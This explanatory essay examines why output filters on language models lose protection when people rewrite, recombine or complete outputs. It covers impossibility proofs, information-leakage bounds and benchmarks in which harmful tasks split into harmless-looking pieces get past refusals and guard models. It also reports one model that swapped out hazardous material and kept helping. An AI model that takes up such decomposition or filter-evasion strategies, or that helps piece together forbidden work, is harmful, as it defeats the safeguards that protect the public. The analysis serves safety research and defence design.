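# How much protection AI output filters lose when a person rewrites, combines or completes what a model produces

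## What output-level safeguards check and what a person can do with the output

Companies that offer language models to the public use controls meant to keep the models from helping with activities such as weapons-making, break-ins and fraud. Most of these controls work on text. A company can train the model to decline certain requests, scan each answer before it reaches the user, or mark the answer so that a later reader can tell where it came from. An *output-level safeguard* is a control that acts on a model's output, or checks it for marks, without tracking what anyone does with it afterwards.

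Text seldom does harm or good until someone uses it. After a filter has checked a model's output, a person may edit it, combine it with other text or fill in what is missing before handing in an essay or sending a letter. How much protection remains after these changes depends on the task and on the safeguard, particularly on what information the safeguard can use.

### What each safeguard sees

In *refusal training*, which takes place before release, developers reward the model for declining requests they consider harmful and for answering the rest. Once in use, the model answers, answers in part or declines based on the conversation, including the user's messages, any files and its own earlier replies. With GPT-5, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted *safe completion*, a form of training that favours a general answer without operational detail over an outright refusal. The model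 normally has no information about what the user got from other sources, or about the user's purpose beyond what the user says.

A *classifier* is a separate, usually smaller model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. An input classifier reads the request, and an *output classifier* reads the answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an input classifier that returns a safe-or-unsafe verdict, the best-fitting policy category, a confidence score for that category, and any other categories that apply. An operator can then, for example, automatically block a request classified as cyber-abuse with high confidence, and send one classified as regulated advice with low confidence to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

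Developers partly choose where the boundary falls. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that treated almost all biology questions as forbidden. When the classifier fires, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, so the user still gets an answer. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut these biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Much of the work of drawing the boundary is describing what is harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), adding training data built from a list of harmless topics made the classifiers over 40% more robust, probably because it helped the researchers set the threshold. However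 well developers draw the boundary, the classifier doesn't check the document in which the answer ends up.

*Provenance tools* are meant to show where a piece of content came from. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words or pixels, which a program with the right key can test for. An attached record is a note in the file, often with a cryptographic signature, that identifies the tool that made it. Neither shows whether the content is harmful. Finding a mark is good evidence that a particular model produced all or much of the content, but failing to find one is only weak evidence about its source, since human writing and the output of unmarked models also lack marks.

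Other detectors need no help from the company that made the model. A plagiarism checker compares a document with a store of earlier documents and reports matching passages. An AI-text detector estimates from the wording alone how likely it is that a model wrote the document. Both receive only the finished text, with no drafts or record of who did what, whereas a filter checks the model's words before anyone edits them.

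### Rewriting, recombination and completion

A school might give its students a writing assistant that will draft a sample paragraph on any topic but won't write a whole essay for marking. A student with an essay due on the causes of the French Revolution asks it for a sample paragraph on bread prices and, another day, for one on the royal debt. Both are ordinary requests, and the assistant writes the paragraphs.

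She puts the paragraphs into her own words. This is *rewriting*, in which a person changes the wording or form of an output but keeps its substance. She then combines them and a passage from her lecture notes into one argument. This is *recombination*, in which a person joins several outputs, each acceptable alone, into something the model would have refused to produce. The essay still lacks a conclusion and sources, so she writes the conclusion and looks up the sources. This is *completion*, in which a person supplies what the model left out.

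Every safeguard worked as intended, but the school still received what the refusal was meant to prevent. The refusal training and the classifiers were applied only to two harmless paragraphs. Any watermark was in the word choices, many of which she has since replaced. The plagiarism checker compares text with earlier documents, and these paragraphs may not match any. An AI-text detector can examine only her final wording, which is partly her own.

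A classmate revising for an exam might send the same two requests, word for word, and never write an essay. Each of the classmate's requests is a *matched benign request*, a harmless user's request for the same help that the forbidden task would need. A filter that stopped the essay-writer would also stop the classmate, because their requests are identical.

The three acts also make very different demands on the person. Rewriting takes little knowledge of the subject, but completion may take a great deal, so a partial answer can still protect there. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent biological-risk evaluator SecureBio, describes a real case from tests of whether models will help to get around the safety screening of DNA orders. An early variant of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biology classifiers switched off, sometimes replaced the hazardous material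 in the request with something harmless and went on helping. SecureBio granted that this can reduce the direct risk but warned that the help could still transfer to harmful inputs. How far it would transfer depends on the person, so a refusal benchmark, which tests only the model, can't measure it.

### What the laboratories run in late 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists three layers of protection around its GPT-6 Astra model: trained refusals, classifiers that act on the whole system, and detection after the event. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes how the classifiers work. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the response with a list of threat types and blocks it if it is high-risk. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers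 that track the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, also has system-level blocks. They stopped every request on SecureBio's DNA-screening benchmark in all three production configurations that SecureBio tried.

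Anthropic's current leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are one model with two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Under this *tiered access*, what the model will do depends partly on who is asking.

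Provenance tools get less coverage in these documents. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of system cards, lists image provenance as one of the subjects of the ChatGPT Images 2.6 card. The safeguards chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card, on biological, chemical and cyber misuse, describes no text watermark. Plagiarism checkers and AI-text detectors are mostly run by schools, publishers and the firms that sell to them.

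OpenAI acknowledges that recombination leaves a gap. Its cyber threat model includes someone who spreads a harmful job over several sessions, accounts or products so that each step is acceptable by itself, and the company also acts against whole accounts. Its biology threat model is more optimistic. OpenAI worries less there about a single answer getting past one layer, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. This expectation, which OpenAI calls a hypothesis, assumes that a person would find it hard to complete the model's output alone.

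### Measuring a loss of protection

The simplest measure is the *refusal rate*, the share of requests that a model declines. It means little unless harmful and harmless requests are counted separately. The *true positive rate* is the share of harmful items that a safeguard flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. On BioTIER, a SecureBio benchmark of dangerous and benign biology questions, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused fewer of the marked requests (66.2%) but allowed more of the benign ones (99%).

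If one request in a thousand is harmful, a safeguard with Astra's rates would stop 829 of the 1,000 harmful requests in every million. It would also stop 4.7% of the harmless ones, or about 47,000, so about 98% of its refusals would fall on innocent users. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge than a benchmark, which would lower that share, but harmful requests may also be much rarer than one in a thousand, which would raise it.

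Refusal rates also depend heavily on the test. On OpenAI's own evaluation, Astra gave safe responses to 99.8% of severe biology prompts without the classifiers. The tests use different questions and score responses differently. BioTIER, for example, also counts a reply as a refusal when it does not substantively answer. The gap between 99.8% and 82.9% therefore does not show a fault in the classifiers.

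Sometimes the result depends entirely on how refusals are counted. In *BioFirewall* (2026), where models screened biological sequences for hazards, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences. Its true positive rate is an order of magnitude higher if every refusal counts as a detection than if refusals are left out of the count. The higher rate is hard to defend here, because the model refused so many benign sequences that its refusals don't show it can recognise a toxin.

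A refusal rate applies only to the configuration tested. The early GPT-6.2 Astra variant that SecureBio tested without biology classifiers refused 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening benchmark, while the production versions at the time refused all of them. The classifiers accounted for nearly all of the refusals, which could not be seen from the production figure alone. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request with the classifiers still off.

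Many classifiers and detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more but also wrongly flags more. The *ROC curve* plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the *area under the ROC curve* summarizes it as one number. This number is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (or, for an AI-text detector, that a machine-written text scores higher than a human one). A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The area includes thresholds that nobody would use. A school that will tolerate a false positive rate of one in a thousand needs to know the true positive rate at that threshold, which can be low even when the area is close to 1.

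All of this concerns what the safeguard flags, and none of it what a person gets done. For that, experimenters use the *misuse success rate*, the share of harmful test tasks that end up completed, and *uplift*, which is how much better someone does with a model than with the best alternative, such as the internet or a weaker model. Working out what a human step costs takes five success rates. Here they are with invented figures:

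| | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Person uses the answers as they come | 60% | 5% |
| Person rewrites, combines or completes them | 70% | 40% |
| Same person with the internet and no model | 35% | 35% |

If the person uses the answers as they come, the safeguard lowers the success rate from 60% to 5%, a drop of 55 points. If the person works on the answers first, it lowers the rate from 70% to 40%, a drop of 30 points. The person's work therefore removes 25 points of protection, nearly half. Compared with the internet alone, which gives this person a 35% success rate, the unguarded model adds 35 points and the guarded one adds 5, so the safeguard still removes 30 of the 35 points of uplift. Both calculations are right, but a paper that reports only the 25 points lost will sound far more alarming than one that reports only the 5 points of uplift that remain.

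Watermarks and detectors have no harmful tasks to count, so the equivalent loss is the drop in their true positive rate after a person edits the text, measured at a fixed false positive rate.

The internet row is usually the hardest to fill in. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days. These are informed opinions about what would have happened, and a second group working without the model would be much better evidence.

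### When a weaker model stands in for the person

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and they are hard to justify when the task is harmful. Many experiments therefore replace the person with a weaker model, which collects answers from a stronger model with safeguards and tries to finish the task. Researchers can run this thousands of times and score every attempt in the same way.

Using a model as a stand-in for a person can overstate what the person would manage. A model reads every answer to the end without getting bored and has absorbed more chemistry and code than most beginners ever will, so it can easily fill a gap that might stop a novice for good. The substitution can also understate what a person would manage, because people have years of training in unusual specialities, colleagues to ask, equipment, and a sense that a result looks wrong, and a determined person can keep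 at a problem for months. Weaker models also improve, so an experiment from two years ago may be a poor guide to what today's stand-in could complete.

How well a weaker model can stand in for a person probably depends most on the kind of task. It is a reasonable proxy for a fairly capable person when the task ends in text or code that a program can check, but if the task ends in laboratory work, the model can do only the part done on paper.

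## Mathematical limits on judging one answer at a time

Unlike an experiment, which can show that a particular filter failed when it was tested, a proof can cover every filter of a given kind, including ones nobody has built yet. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, and the conclusions here depend heavily on them.

The proofs most relevant to rewriting, recombination and completion come from two groups, one led by David Glukhov of the University of Toronto and the other including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Their papers prove quite different things, and together they don't show that filtering can't work. The argument about recombination is the least mathematical.

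### Permitted pieces and forbidden wholes

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define filtering, which they call censorship, as restricting a model's output to a set of permitted texts. The filter passes on a permitted answer unchanged and replaces any other answer with a permitted text, such as a statement that the model can't answer. The provider may define the permitted set by wording, for example by banning a list of slurs, or by meaning, for example by forbidding instructions for illegal acts. The definition also covers a perfect filter, one that never misclassifies the text it checks.

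Recombination gets past the perfect filter too. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text as *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where the *e*'s are pieces and *S* is the structure that joins them. For the student writing an essay, the pieces are the paragraphs on bread prices and the royal debt, and *S* is the argument that connects them. The filter checks each paragraph against the permitted set and correctly finds it there. The student already knows the argument, so *S* never passes through the filter.

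This result is nearly trivial, because almost any text breaks down into parts that nobody would ban, and eventually into single letters. As the paper acknowledges, though, a model that only types letters is no help to a person who doesn't already know what to spell. The pieces help only someone who knows *S* and which pieces to ask for. A filter that judges each answer separately therefore can't guarantee protection, but in practice it protects more when more of the task's difficulty lies in *S*. Withholding *S* would protect little if the task were an essay on the French Revolution, because most students can supply the structure themselves. But when the hard part of a task is fitting the pieces together, a filter that withholds *S* may withhold most of what the person needs.

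A provider could close the gap by approving every allowed request and answer in advance and checking all their combinations. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the model would then function as a large lookup table, and that the checking could take an unreasonable amount of effort.

Their impossibility theorem concerns an unusual kind of rewriting, in which the model changes the wording of its own answer at the user's request and the user then reverses the change. The theorem assumes that the model can carry out any reversible change a user specifies, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden after the change if the recipient can undo it. Any text can be turned into any other by some reversible change, so any innocent-looking answer could be a forbidden one in altered form. A filter that sees only the answer, and has no information about what the user can undo, cannot distinguish the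 two, so to be consistent it must permit everything or nothing.

That is a much stricter standard than any provider applies, because the filter must reject anything that *might* be forbidden text in disguise. The user also has to tell the model what change to make, and a safeguard that reads both the request and the answer can use that as evidence. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't apply to such safeguards, although recombination still gets past them.

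Computability theory sets a further limit. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour, so no filter can reliably recognise all the harmful programs a model might write. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives an exact condition for models that can produce every finite text. A filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If there is no such algorithm, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs. But real models stop at a maximum length, so their possible outputs are finite in number and an exact filter exists in principle, even if only as an extremely long list.

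This seems to contradict the impossibility theorem of 2023, which also covers outputs of limited length. Amer and colleagues explain that the results differ because they treat the forbidden outputs as a fixed set of texts, whereas for Glukhov's group that set depends on what the recipient can decode. An output filter works best when harm depends only on the text, but harm often also depends on how people rewrite, combine and complete outputs.

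Filters can do very well when everything they must block can be listed in advance. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched each response for a known set of secret values leaked none of them in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually broke. That filter only had to check for items on a finite list, without interpreting the response. Nobody can write a similar list covering every response that would help someone with an essay or a weapon.

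### Measuring a leak in bits

If what a person learns matters more than the text, a provider could try to limit the learning. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, work out what that would take. They consider someone who wants the answer to a forbidden question and already has some belief about it. Before using the model, the person gives the right answer a probability p(before), and after reading the model's replies, a probability p(after). The leak is

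p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)]

and comes out in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. Take a question with four possible answers. A person who begins with a blind guess, 0.25, and ends at 0.50 has doubled their belief. The logarithm of 2 is 1, so the leak is 0.50 × 1 = 0.5 bits. A person who goes from 0.25 to certainty gains 2 bits.

The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold, even though someone at 0.009 still has almost no idea of the answer. Multiplying by p(after) makes the first leak about 2.9 bits and the second about 0.03. The measure also counts only movement towards the forbidden conclusion, because the provider has no reason to mind if a reply makes someone confident of a permitted one.

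Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leak from any one answer to at most ε, whatever the person asks and whatever they believed beforehand. For *k* answers, Glukhov and colleagues prove that

total leak ≤ *k*ε + dependence between the answers

With ε at 0.05 bits per answer, the leaks from ten answers add up to *k*ε = 0.5 bits, enough to take someone from 0.25 to 0.50.

The dependence term is more troublesome. It measures how much information each answer shares with the earlier ones once the right conclusion is given. It is zero if the answers are then independent, or if the conclusion fixes them completely, but it can also be very large. For example, a safe's four-digit code can be split into two numbers that add up to it (dropping any fifth digit), with the first picked at random. Either number alone leaves all 10,000 codes equally likely, so it leaks nothing, but both together reveal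 the code, a leak of about 13.3 bits. The whole code can therefore leak even when ε is zero. Real answers are presumably less extreme, but a safeguard that scores them one at a time controls only *k*ε, and someone who combines them can also exploit the dependence.

Glukhov and colleagues show that the per-answer limit is achievable by constructing a safeguard that meets it. They use *randomised response*, a technique that survey researchers use to protect the people they question. The safeguard passes on the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns something useless, such as an empty reply. The value of *t* is the permitted leak divided by the worst leak that any answer could cause, capped at 1. If the worst leak is 0.5 bits, as in the example, and the provider allows 0.05 bits per answer, *t* is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, so the safeguard passes on one real answer in ten on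 average.

The model also answers only one in ten requests from harmless users, and the paper proves that its expected usefulness falls to exactly *t* times what it was. The provider may well need to be stricter still. To limit ten answers to a combined 0.05 bits, even if the answers were independent, it would have to allow 0.005 bits each, and the model would then answer one request in a hundred, which few people would pay for.

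A more general theorem restricts how much any safeguard, even one less crude than random blanks, could spare harmless users. Under any safeguard that meets the limit, a harmless user can learn from an answer at most the sum of three quantities: ε, the uncertainty that would remain about their own question if the forbidden question were settled, and the amount by which the answer moves a harmful user towards permitted conclusions. For someone asking about an unrelated subject, the remaining uncertainty is large, so the theorem doesn't reduce what they can learn. With a matched benign request, the forbidden answer would also settle the harmless user's question, so no uncertainty remains and the user can learn no more than ε unless the reply steers people towards permitted conclusions.

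A provider could hardly apply any of this directly. The worst leak is a maximum over every possible request and a range of starting beliefs, and nobody knows p(before) for a member of the public, which would be very different for a chemist and a teenager. When a weaker model stands in for the person, as in the paper's experiments, researchers can read the probabilities directly from the model. With human users, the provider would have to assume the worst case and answer very little.

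### The parallel with data privacy

Glukhov and colleagues compare the position of AI safety with an earlier mistake in data privacy. Organisations that published records about people removed names and other direct identifiers, and judged each release by whether any remained. But some combinations of ordinary attributes belonged to only one person, who could be identified by anyone with a second source that listed the same attributes with names. For example, a hospital might publish ages, postcodes and diagnoses without names, while a bowls club publishes its members' names, ages and postcodes. If only one 71-year-old lives in a certain postcode and she is on both lists, the lists together reveal her diagnosis, although neither does so alone.

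The remedy was *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006. The publisher limits how much a release can depend on any one person's record, instead of checking whether the release contains a name. Publishers usually do this by adding a controlled amount of random noise, and they can then add up the loss of privacy over many releases. The per-answer limit and the sum over *k* answers follow the same pattern.

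The comparison with dataset privacy is more useful for explaining why one-at-a-time checks fail than for finding a remedy. Noise added to a dataset can hinder a snoop looking for one record far more than a statistician, who wants totals that barely change when one record is blurred. Harmless and harmful users of a language model often want the same fact, so noise that makes an answer useless to harmful users also makes it useless to harmless ones. The publisher of a dataset also knows that it needs to protect the rows of its own table, whereas a model provider would have to specify the forbidden conclusions in advance, which is much harder.

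### Filters with less time than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) takes a cryptographic approach to *external* filters, which have no access to the model's architecture or weights. Developers may query the model and train the filter on its replies, but in use the filter works from the text.

Their main theorem is that for some models no efficient prompt filter exists. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of generating harmful prompts, about as quickly as the innocent ones, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are quick to make, but solving one takes a set number of steps that can't be split among many computers. The classic version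 assumes there is no shortcut for repeatedly squaring a number, modulo the product of two large primes, without knowing the primes. The later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also assumes *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Under these assumptions, a specially constructed model has time to recover a hidden request, while a much faster filter can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

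Ball and colleagues grant that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. They therefore study outputs whose harm is hard to assess, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They represent the eventual harm by a measure that neither the model nor the filter has access to, and that may take far more time to compute than either has. Here, again assuming time-lock puzzles exist, every model has a counterpart of similar speed that produces harmful outputs, and no efficient filter can distinguish these from the original model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

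In the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues conclude that output filters fail if they are computationally weaker than whoever or whatever receives the output. Completion by a person fits that description fairly well, because a filter may have about a second to judge an answer that the person will then work on for a month.

The prompt theorem requires a model that looks for a hidden puzzle in its prompts and follows what it finds inside. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have turned out to be real before. A flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, for example, seemed a theoretical edge case until attackers used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. They add in the later version that an outside auditor's filter has to work for whatever model it is given.

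Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a study, inspired by the theorem, that got forbidden requests past the filters of several deployed chatbots without using any real cryptography. Those filters were evidently too weak for the models behind them, which a provider can partly correct by giving the filter more computing time. The conference paper itself tested two small open filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, which let through 34% and 79% of 1,097 known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). This test is less relevant because the prompts contained no time-lock puzzles, so the filters' mistakes were ordinary misclassifications.

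According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), the prompt theorem applies to a filter that gets *t*ᶜ steps when the model takes *t*, where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *c* is one half and the model takes a trillion steps, the filter gets a million. For large *t*, the theorem doesn't cover a filter with a tenth of the model's time. Ball and colleagues therefore go further than they have proved when they conclude that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability.

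Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) object to the output theorem on other grounds in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. In the theorem's proof, the adversary designs both the model and the measure of harm, and the model's answers carry a covert message that the filter can't detect and only the measure can decode. An innocent prompt with an innocent-looking answer then counts as harmful because of that message. By their definitions, such a model already fails *completeness*, the requirement that it behave properly when nobody is attacking it.

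This objection is fair when a company filters its own model, because the company has no reason to plant such messages. It is weaker when an auditor distrusts the model, which is the case Ball's group had in mind. More encouragingly, Villa and colleagues also prove that if one model proposes answers and another accepts or rejects them, and each meets its own requirements, the pair meets both sets. They add, citing Ball's group, that the judge may have to be about as complex as the model it judges.

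The theorems about external filters also don't cover the classifiers that OpenAI runs on GPT-6 Astra's internal activity. Recombination is still a problem for these classifiers, because the internal activity that produces a harmless paragraph on bread prices probably looks harmless too.

### From worst cases to expected losses

These proofs establish that failures must exist under certain conditions, but none gives a failure rate, so failures could still be rare. Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs and any tolerance above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks a permitted one with a probability below the tolerance. Their filter allows only a finite list of approved texts, so nobody would build it, but it shows that a filter can be almost always right even when a perfect one is impossible.

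Attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose that a fraction α of all uses come from an adversary, that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and that each such output does at least λ of damage. The expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ, however low the average error. With one adversarial use in a million, one success in ten attempts and $10 million of damage per success, the expected loss is at least $1 per use. If a better filter cuts the success rate to one in a hundred, this minimum falls to ten cents, so even an imperfect filter may prevent a great deal of harm.

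The calculation leaves out recombination, which Amer and colleagues exclude from their analysis. Even if a filter reduced σ to zero, so that no forbidden output got through, people could still combine permitted outputs into something forbidden.

Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found that giving an ordinary filter more computation lowered the estimated rate of harmful outputs across a range of open and hosted models, but the rate levelled off above zero. This fits the theory, although scoring errors can also make an estimated rate level off. In either case, the extra computation provided real protection up to that point.

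A filter can also help by making an attack slower. According to *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), the minimum number of requests an attacker needs to reach a given error rate is log(1/error rate) divided by the number of bits leaked per request. For an error rate of 1%, the numerator is about 6.6 bits, so an attacker needs at least 14 requests if each leaks 0.5 bits and at least 133 if each leaks 0.05. The number of requests closely followed this rule in tests on seven models. Revealing a model's reasoning or its token probabilities added about half a bit per request and cut the median number of requests needed for a jailbreak from thousands to tens, so providers have some control over how many requests an attack takes.

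Those tests covered jailbreaks and similar attacks, and the paper measures leakage differently from Glukhov's, so the figures don't transfer directly to someone collecting permitted answers. For that person too, though, a filter that cuts leakage tenfold probably leaves the forbidden conclusion within reach but makes it take about ten times as much work, and some people will give up or find it quicker to search the internet. A provider that counts requests is also more likely to notice 133 from one account than 14.

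## Experiments with divided tasks and partial answers

Experiments can measure how often permitted answers add up to a forbidden result. In an early one, reported in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) used a strong model with safeguards and a weak model together to write deliberately vulnerable code. One pairing succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers still compare presenting a harmful task whole with presenting it in pieces.

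### Harmful office work in pieces

The fullest recent test is DecompBench, from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026). It is built for *agents*, language models that can operate software by themselves. Its 253 harmful tasks take place in a simulated company with a database, a code repository, file storage and a chat system. They range from data theft to harassment, and nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each a chain of dependent steps in which no single step does the harm, and used programs to fill in the details.

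An agent received each task either as one request or as a series of pieces, six on average. When it received pieces, it had no memory of the earlier ones. A task counted as completed only if the result passed every check, and as refused if the agent declined even one piece. About three quarters of the checks tested fixed conditions, such as whether a certain row had appeared in the database. A language model helped judge the rest, and in a sample of 150 of those, its verdict matched a human's 91% of the time.

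Kothamasu and colleagues ran all 1,522 pieces, one at a time, through three guard models, which are classifiers that anyone can download. Each model classified about 97% of the pieces as harmless. A human checked 150 of the pieces and agreed with the models' labels at least 94% of the time.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, in pieces | Completed, whole | Completed, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
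| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

Six of the seven agents refused nearly all of the whole tasks but few of the divided ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small programming model, refused few of the whole tasks, so it had less protection to lose. The high refusal rates for whole tasks are probably due in part to how plainly the tasks state their purpose. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on BioTIER's biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts in that set.

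The guards let through 97% of the pieces, which slightly understates how much filtering could help. The remaining 3% is about 46 pieces, and if each belonged to a different task, blocking them would interrupt 18% of the tasks, though a person could do a blocked step by hand. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the same guards would interrupt honest office work, which the experiment didn't measure.

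The two strongest models completed fewer of the divided tasks than their makers' smaller, older ones. More frequent refusals can account for at most 11 points of the 20-point gap between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 8 points of the 25-point gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5. After reading the transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the failures to overthinking. They ran each of the large models only once, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the results give no sign that a more capable agent is automatically more useful for misuse.

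Most failures on divided tasks happened because the agent tried and made a mistake. Refusals accounted for between 3% and 32% of failures, depending on the agent. One agent repeatedly sent commands that the database couldn't read and eventually ran out of steps. Another forged otherwise convincing records but copied the identity numbers of real ones, leaving obvious duplicates. In 57% of GPT-5-mini's failures, the first mistake came in the last third of the pieces, after much of the work was done.

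These errors are poor protection. Developers are trying to eliminate them for their honest customers, and a person supervising the agent could correct some of them in a minute. The benchmark tested the agent without a supervisor, so a competent user may well achieve higher completion rates.

As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the whole tasks to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with its refusals removed. It declined none of the 253 tasks but also completed none, which shows that removing refusals alone isn't enough. But they didn't test the small model on the pieces, a comparison that matters more for uplift. The small model is also a weak alternative to a guarded model by the standards of late 2026. GLM-5.3, which is free to download, completed 53% of the divided tasks with its refusals still in place. Anyone able to remove those refusals might have little need to give a guarded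 model either the whole task or its pieces. DecompBench therefore gives good evidence that refusals depend on how much of the task the model receives at once, but much weaker evidence about how much harm a guarded model adds.

### Biology questions with a weaker helper

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, come closer to measuring uplift. They developed their test questions mainly to study monitors that follow a user over time, but they also report misuse success rates. Qwen2.5-7B, a weak model without safeguards, stands in for the person, and the tasks are harmful biology questions that it can't answer alone.

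GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When the weak model collected and combined GPT-5's answers, the rate rose to 45.3%, or 50.6% with an improved version of the method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 3% to between 42% and 46%. Dividing a task helps by getting around refusals, so it adds little when a model seldom refuses. OpenAI's o3-mini, which answered 78% correctly when asked directly, gained only three or four percentage points.

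GPT-5 still answered only 48.3% of the pieces. The safeguards did much better here than in DecompBench, where GPT-5 refused some part of only 9% of the tasks. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because a fragment of a dangerous biology question is often still recognisable as one, whereas a fragment of an accounting fraud looks like ordinary accounting.

The rise from 1.3% to about half overstates what the strong model contributed. Random guessing would get a quarter of the four-option multiple-choice questions right, but a refusal scores zero, so GPT-5 did worse than guessing when asked directly. The weak model's unaided score is a better baseline. In a control where the weak model answered its own pieces, it scored between 28% and 33%, which puts the uplift from GPT-5 between 12 and 23 points.

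An unguarded strong model would have added far more. Brown and colleagues kept only questions on which three strong models that didn't refuse to answer agreed, and treated the agreed answer as correct, so those models scored 100% by definition. They didn't test GPT-5 without safeguards, but if it had scored close to 100%, it would have added roughly 70 points. In that case, GPT-5's safeguards still removed between two thirds and four fifths of the uplift, even when an adversary divided the task.

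With only 50 questions, a model that gets half of them right could easily score 14 points higher or lower on a fresh set of the same size. The published margins of about two points are far too narrow to include that uncertainty, and probably reflect repeated runs on the same questions. An additional set of cybersecurity questions, which showed a smaller uplift, has only 15.

The way the questions were selected also affects the results. About 1% of the candidates passed a series of filters, which kept questions that two Claude models refused and weak models usually got wrong. These filters favour a large gap between asking directly and dividing the task, which is appropriate for testing defences but makes the set a bad sample of what people with harmful purposes want to know. No expert panel confirmed the answers. Picking one of four options is also much easier than producing a procedure that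 works, because the options narrow the search and reasoning with a mistaken step can still lead to the right choice.

Two of the three models that fixed the answers, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are also free to download, so the questions were hard for the stand-in but not for every model outside the providers' control. When Brown and colleagues replaced the stand-in with Qwen3-235B, it scored 73% both alone and with help from GPT-5. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 68% to 78% with help. As freely available models improve, the guarded model's help adds less, so a safeguard on it provides less protection.

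Dividing a question can also give worse results than asking it directly, as it did on an older set of biology questions that strong models answer without objection. The weak model has to work out what to ask, may ask the wrong things, and then has to draw a conclusion from answers written without the original question in mind. Only an adversary whose direct question would be refused has a reason to accept this, so even a refusal that can be circumvented leaves the adversary with a less capable assistant than everyone else has.

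### Leaving a part out on purpose

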